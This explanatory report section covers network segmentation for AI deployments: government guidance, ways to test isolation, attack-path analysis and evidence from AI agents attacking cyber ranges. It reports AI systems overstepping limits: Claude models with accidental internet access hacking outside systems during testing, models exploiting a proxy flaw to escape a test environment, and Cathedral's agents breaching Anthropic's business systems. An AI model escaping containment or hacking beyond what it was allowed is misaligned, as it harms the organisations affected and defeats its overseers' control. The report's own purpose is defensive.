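Official advice has moved from protecting an AI system as a whole towards controlling the connections inside it. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six other agencies, focuses on the boundary between the AI system and the rest of an organisation's IT. It is a sensible starting point but gives an operator little help in deciding whether F may connect to C.

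The guidance on agents that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May directly addresses such connections. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out an assistant that issues refunds. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) referred organisations to this guidance in advice that also mentions ways to interrupt or halt an agent.

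CISA's microsegmentation guidance covers networks in general. In it, CISA describes large segments as simpler to manage but too coarse for current threats, and recommends converting a network in stages. CISA promised a technical guide to follow this first part, but none appears to have come out by early December 2026.

NIST is working on more specific guidance, called control overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that an overlay is a complete set of security controls that NIST has adapted to a particular use. The planned overlays include ones for language-model assistants, single agents and multi-agent systems. So far, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists only a concept paper from August 2025 and a January 2026 outline for predictive AI. A company building the example deployment therefore has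 no finished overlay to follow.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a September order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence". NIST renamed the project in October to comply, but the project's subject is the same.

The European standards organisation ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* in December 2025. It requires operators to keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them, and to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. It does not explicitly require them to segment the services they deploy. An operator could arguably meet the standard with all ten services on one open network, if its risk assessment justified that.

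| Guidance | Boundaries | Checks on callers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, 2024 | Around the AI system, with a stricter zone for model weights | Logins for APIs, permissions by role or preferably by attributes | No |
| CISA, 2025 | Small segments around related resources | Identity, device and connection details, before and during a session | No, but it supports a rule that binds US federal civilian agencies |
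| ETSI, 2025 | Separate environments for development | Access controls for APIs, models and data | Not by itself |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, 2026 | Separate domains for high-risk agents | Mutual TLS, separate keys, a decision for each request | No |
| NIST overlays | Not yet published for assistants or agents | Not yet published for assistants or agents | No |

The binding rule behind CISA's guidance is memorandum M-22-09, which the White House budget office issued in January 2022. It requires federal civilian agencies to "meaningfully isolate environments", so that an intruder in one application can't easily move to another. The memorandum doesn't bind private companies. NIST's zero trust documents are also voluntary for them, and *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* states that its recommended practices have no statutory authority.

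The ETSI standard uses "shall" only to set out what an organisation must do to conform, so the word doesn't make the standard compulsory. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. The Estonian body's entry for it, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind it. A customer can still make the standard binding on a supplier through a contract, but if the customer also wants the supplier to segment its services, the contract should require that separately.

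## How can an operator test the isolation, and how well does it work?

An operator can check the example's network in five ways: scan it from the internet, try connections from the container of the front-end model (F), calculate the permitted paths from the configuration, repeat the connection attempts with every change, and set alerts for unexpected changes to the rules. Each check misses problems that another can find. It is harder to establish how much the isolation would slow a real intruder, because most published evidence comes from models and simulated networks.

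### Testing from outside and from the front end

A scan from outside tries every port on every public address the company owns. In the example, only port 443 on the public proxy (P) should answer. The scan can find a load balancer that an engineer made public by accident, but only if its address is on the list of addresses to scan. The operator should therefore take that list from the cloud provider's records, because a network diagram shows only the intended design. A weekly scan can miss a port that was open for an afternoon, and no outside scan covers connections between the ten services.

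To test those, the operator tries connections from F's own container, because an intruder on F would have the same address, labels and routes. Production containers often lack network tools, but Kubernetes can attach a temporary debugging container that shares F's network. From there the operator tries to connect to the other nine services on every port they use, then tries to reach an outside address, look up an outside name and reach the metadata service.

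A connection attempt can succeed, be refused at once, or get no reply. A refusal usually means the packet reached the machine but no program was listening on that port. In that case the firewall is letting F's traffic through, and F will be able to connect as soon as a program starts listening there. No reply usually means a firewall dropped the packet, but a machine that is switched off gives the same result. The operator should therefore confirm that the orchestrator (O) can reach the cache (C) before testing whether F can.

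If F runs as 12 copies on different machines, a test from one copy doesn't cover the others, because the network plug-in may have failed on another machine.

With ten services, an operator can test all 90 ordered pairs. A network of 1,000 machines has 499,500 pairs, even ignoring direction. *How segmented is my network?* (Dube, 2026) proposes testing a random sample to estimate "segmentedness", the share of pairs that cannot communicate. For 95% confidence and a margin of 10 percentage points, the required sample size is 1.96² / (4 × 0.1²) = 96.04, so 97 pairs are enough for a network of any size. In the ten-service example, 12 of the 45 undirected pairs are connected, so the segmentedness is 73%.

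This number helps track a large network from one quarter to the next, but it is a poor way to find a single dangerous opening. Dube calculates that even if all 97 attempts fail, up to 1.5% of pairs could be open, which is about 7,500 pairs among 1,000 machines. That bound assumes beforehand that about 1% of pairs are open, and without the assumption it would be about 3%. The sample has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of including a particular pair, such as F and C. Even if it included that pair, the suggested tests would miss a stray rule that let F reach C on port 6379 alone, because they use only ping and ports 80, 443 and 53.

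### Calculating paths from the configuration

A configuration analyser reads the addresses, route tables and firewall rules, then calculates which packets could get from one machine to another. It sends no traffic. AWS's Reachability Analyzer and the open-source program Batfish both work this way.

The analyser works with sets of packets. To find out whether F can connect to C in the cloud version of the example, it could proceed as follows:

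1. It starts with every TCP packet that F, at 10.20.1.10, could send inside the private network. There are about 4.3 billion combinations of destination address and port (65,536 × 65,536), which the analyser stores as a few ranges instead of a list.
2. It applies F's outbound rules. Only packets to O on port 8080 and to the telemetry collector (T) on port 4317 remain. Where a rule names a group, the analyser substitutes the addresses of the group's current members.
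3. It applies the route table. The local route covers O and T, so the set stays the same.
4. It applies the inbound rules at C, which accept only packets from O on port 6379. No packet is left.

The analyser takes the intersection of the sets that each stage permits, and a path exists if the intersection isn't empty. It can also leave out one stage. The intersection for C is still empty without F's outbound rules, so C stays protected if someone loosens them.

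If an administrator attaches the broad "internal" group described earlier to all ten services, the same calculation shows that F can send packets to C on every port. The analyser can print an example packet and list the rules that allow it. The result includes ports on which no program is listening yet. Some analysers can also check a proposed change before it takes effect.

The calculation assumes that the network enforces the rules as written. If a Kubernetes cluster's plug-in ignores network policies, an analyser that reads those policies would report 78 closed pairs, while a connection test from F would find all of them open. A cloud provider's analyser may also miss the rules inside a container cluster or on a server's own firewall. Analysers that only read rules cannot show whether a service requires a password, or whether a customer can trick O into fetching an internal address.

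Language models can look for mistakes that such a calculation doesn't cover. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, spent two weeks using several models to search for misconfigurations in a staging copy of its own cloud platform. AISI found and fixed several real problems, including one that nobody had discovered before. There is no guarantee that a model has considered every path, so its review supplements the analyser rather than replacing it.

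### Tests at every change, and alerts in between

A negative test passes when a connection fails. The example needs 78 negative tests, one for each forbidden pair, and 12 positive tests for the permitted connections. If each attempt is limited to two seconds, running the 78 negative tests one after another takes less than three minutes. Testing all 65,535 ports for every forbidden pair would require more than five million attempts. At each change, the operator can therefore test only the ports in use and check the rest with the analyser or a slower overnight scan.

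The deployment system should run the tests after every change to the rules, the containers or the network plug-in, and undo the change if a test fails. The hospital in Bonn can also rerun its automated tests after each update. The tests of permitted connections also protect against a false pass. If the test container has no working network, all 78 forbidden connections fail as they should, but the 12 permitted ones fail too.

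A staging copy may have a different plug-in version or different labels, so the tests should run in production as well. They are also worth running before any risky job. Kelley (2026), in *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing*, reports that three Claude models had internet access by mistake during security evaluations, and that each took a different approach to hacking outside systems. A simple safeguard against this kind of mistake is a script that tries to reach the internet before each evaluation and cancels the run if it succeeds.

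Connection tests can set off intrusion alarms, so Dube suggests arranging with the security team to suppress the alarms. In the example, it is better to leave the alarm on and check that it fires. An intruder on F would try to connect to C, so the same test can check both the firewall and the alarm. If staff permanently silence alerts from F's address, a real intruder's attempts from F will raise no alert either.

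Rules also change between deployments, for example when an engineer opens a port to fix a fault and forgets to close it. To catch this drift, a program compares the live configuration with the approved one and raises an alert if they differ. The comparison has to cover group membership, pod labels and routes as well as firewall rules. It can't detect a mistake in the approved configuration. An AI agent could exploit a change before a daily comparison finds it, so changes to the most important rules should trigger an alert immediately.

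### How far an intruder on F can get

The same information shows how far an intruder with code access to F could go. On the open network, they could reach all nine other services directly. With the twelve connections, each service they take over lets them reach only a few more.

| Service the intruder takes over | New services within reach |
|---|---|
| F | O, T |
| O | The AI gateway (G), C, the vector store (V) |
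| T | The trace store (S) |
| G | The inference cluster (I) |
| C, V, S or I | None |

The intruder can connect directly to two services, O and T. A second compromise gives access to G, C and V if it is of O, or to S if it is of T. A third compromise gives access to one more service. The intruder can't reach P or the dashboard (D).

Repeating this for all ten starting points gives 28 ordered pairs joined by a chain of connections, 12 directly and 16 through other services. The remaining 62 pairs have no chain.

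O matters far more than the other services. An intruder on F can reach only T and S unless O has a flaw that is exploitable from F. Through such a flaw, the intruder immediately reaches G, C and V, with O's credentials for all three. Money for code review and close monitoring is therefore better spent on O than spread evenly over the ten services.

Counting steps ignores how difficult each one is. Nagaraja and Bahsi account for difficulty using attack-defence trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal down into the conditions and actions it requires. They score each action using CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws, and combine the scores along a path. An operator can then compare sets of defences by how much they lower a path's score and what they cost. The scores come from judgements about a modelled system and don't measure how often attacks succeed.

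Extra steps also give defenders more chances to notice an intruder. To run code on I, an intruder on F has to break into only I on the open network, but into O, G and I with the twelve connections. Suppose, for illustration, that each break-in independently had a 40% chance of raising an alert. The chance of at least one alert would then rise from 40% to 78%. An alert helps only if someone acts on it before the intruder finishes.

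An intruder on O can use the company's models through G without controlling G or I, because O holds a valid key for G. An attack can also travel in data in the opposite direction to a connection, as when O loads a poisoned entry from C or D displays a harmful script stored in S. The 28 pairs are therefore a minimum for what a compromise can affect.

Even a single permitted network path can be enough for a model to escape. SANS, a security training organisation, describes an OpenAI test environment whose only network path led to a package proxy. The models under test found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and used it to escape.

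### Measured effects of segmentation

Most studies of segmentation calculate its effect on a model of a network. *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) mapped a network's connections and the attacks they made possible, before and after dividing the network into very small segments. Scores for exposure and resistance to attack improved by 60% to 90%. Removing connections is bound to improve such scores, and the study didn't test whether attackers found the network harder to break into. One of the four authors worked for ditno, a security company.

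Which connections an operator removes matters at least as much as how many. In the model in *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019), separating 15% of the links between users and machines cut an attacker's reach to nearly a third of its original value. The most effective strategy started with the machines that had the most links, which would be O in the example. The drawback was that the strategies that reduced reach the most also required more additional user accounts.

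Dube's review of earlier research includes one experiment closer to a real attack. Researchers simulated an attack on a flat network and on one with firewalls between zones, and lateral movement succeeded less often on the network with firewalls. In another experiment in the review, fine-grained segmentation added very little delay and caused no packet loss.

None of this work studied AI deployments. No published study appears to have run the same attacks against an AI deployment with and without segmentation, so nobody can say by what percentage the twelve connections would reduce successful intrusions.

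### AI agents as attackers

Researchers have tested AI agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one range, The Last Ones, as a 32-step attack on a company network with four subnets and about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed this attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. Both ranges had planned routes for the attacker and no one defending them.

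Agents had much lower success rates on a harder set of networks. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight ranges with 156 internal machines, only 43 of which were part of an attack route. The ranges limited which machines could reach which, so an agent had to move through compromised machines instead of scanning everything at once. Each agent had two hours and at most 500 steps per range. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in the Codex coding tool, completed 31.7% of the tasks on average, and 46.3% when given hints about the layout and specific weaknesses.

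The agents wasted much of their time on machines with no exploitable weakness. In one failed task, they took over an internal wiki but didn't search it properly for the credentials they needed to continue. They also repeatedly connected to honeypots, including in ranges with defences. An operator can use this by placing a honeypot in each segment. Legitimate programs have no reason to connect to it, so a single connection justifies an alert.

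These failures may already be out of date. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a more secure network with no planted route. Its designers had modelled likely threats and had experts review the design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was about $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

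Because of a setup mistake, the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. Zero Energy is therefore a weaker test of breaking in from outside, but it is more relevant to the example, where the intruder already controls F. The mistake is also a good reason to run connection tests, since a careful design review did not prevent it.

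Other conditions limit how far the result applies to a working company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching it. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems. The result also doesn't show how much any single control, such as segmentation, slowed the models. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

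Safeguards on commercial models give defenders only limited time. AISI found that in mid-2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring, were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2. Operators should therefore expect ordinary criminals to have agents that can work through several network segments, if they don't already.

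Stolen credentials make network segments much easier to cross. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test in which the consulting company Booz Allen scored models from network and security logs instead of the models' own reports. Claude Mythos gained administrator control on every attempt when it had a stolen employee login. It was also the only model that broke in from outside without one.

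*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) also tested an AI attacker against a network with seven segments and about 20 machines. The attacker took over the whole network when nobody defended it. Some equipment had default passwords, and staff had reused passwords across services, so the attacker could log in where it might otherwise have had to exploit a software flaw. The researchers then added AI defenders, and in at least one defended setup the attacker captured none of its targets. Segmentation seems most valuable when someone is ready to respond during the extra time it provides.

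### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered the business systems of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which draws on The Washington Post, reports that the agents had been running for less than 12 hours. They got in through flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales, and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed limited internal information, all of it linked to IT, sales and human resources systems.

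Anthropic said that the agents did not reach model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it blocked the access the same day.

The case is better evidence of how intruders get in than of how well segmentation works. The most valuable systems stayed untouched, but Anthropic credited monitoring in its statement, and the agents may never have tried to reach the weights. An operator could test all 90 pairs in the example every day and still overlook a sales program that another company supplies, unless it is on the list of systems to test.
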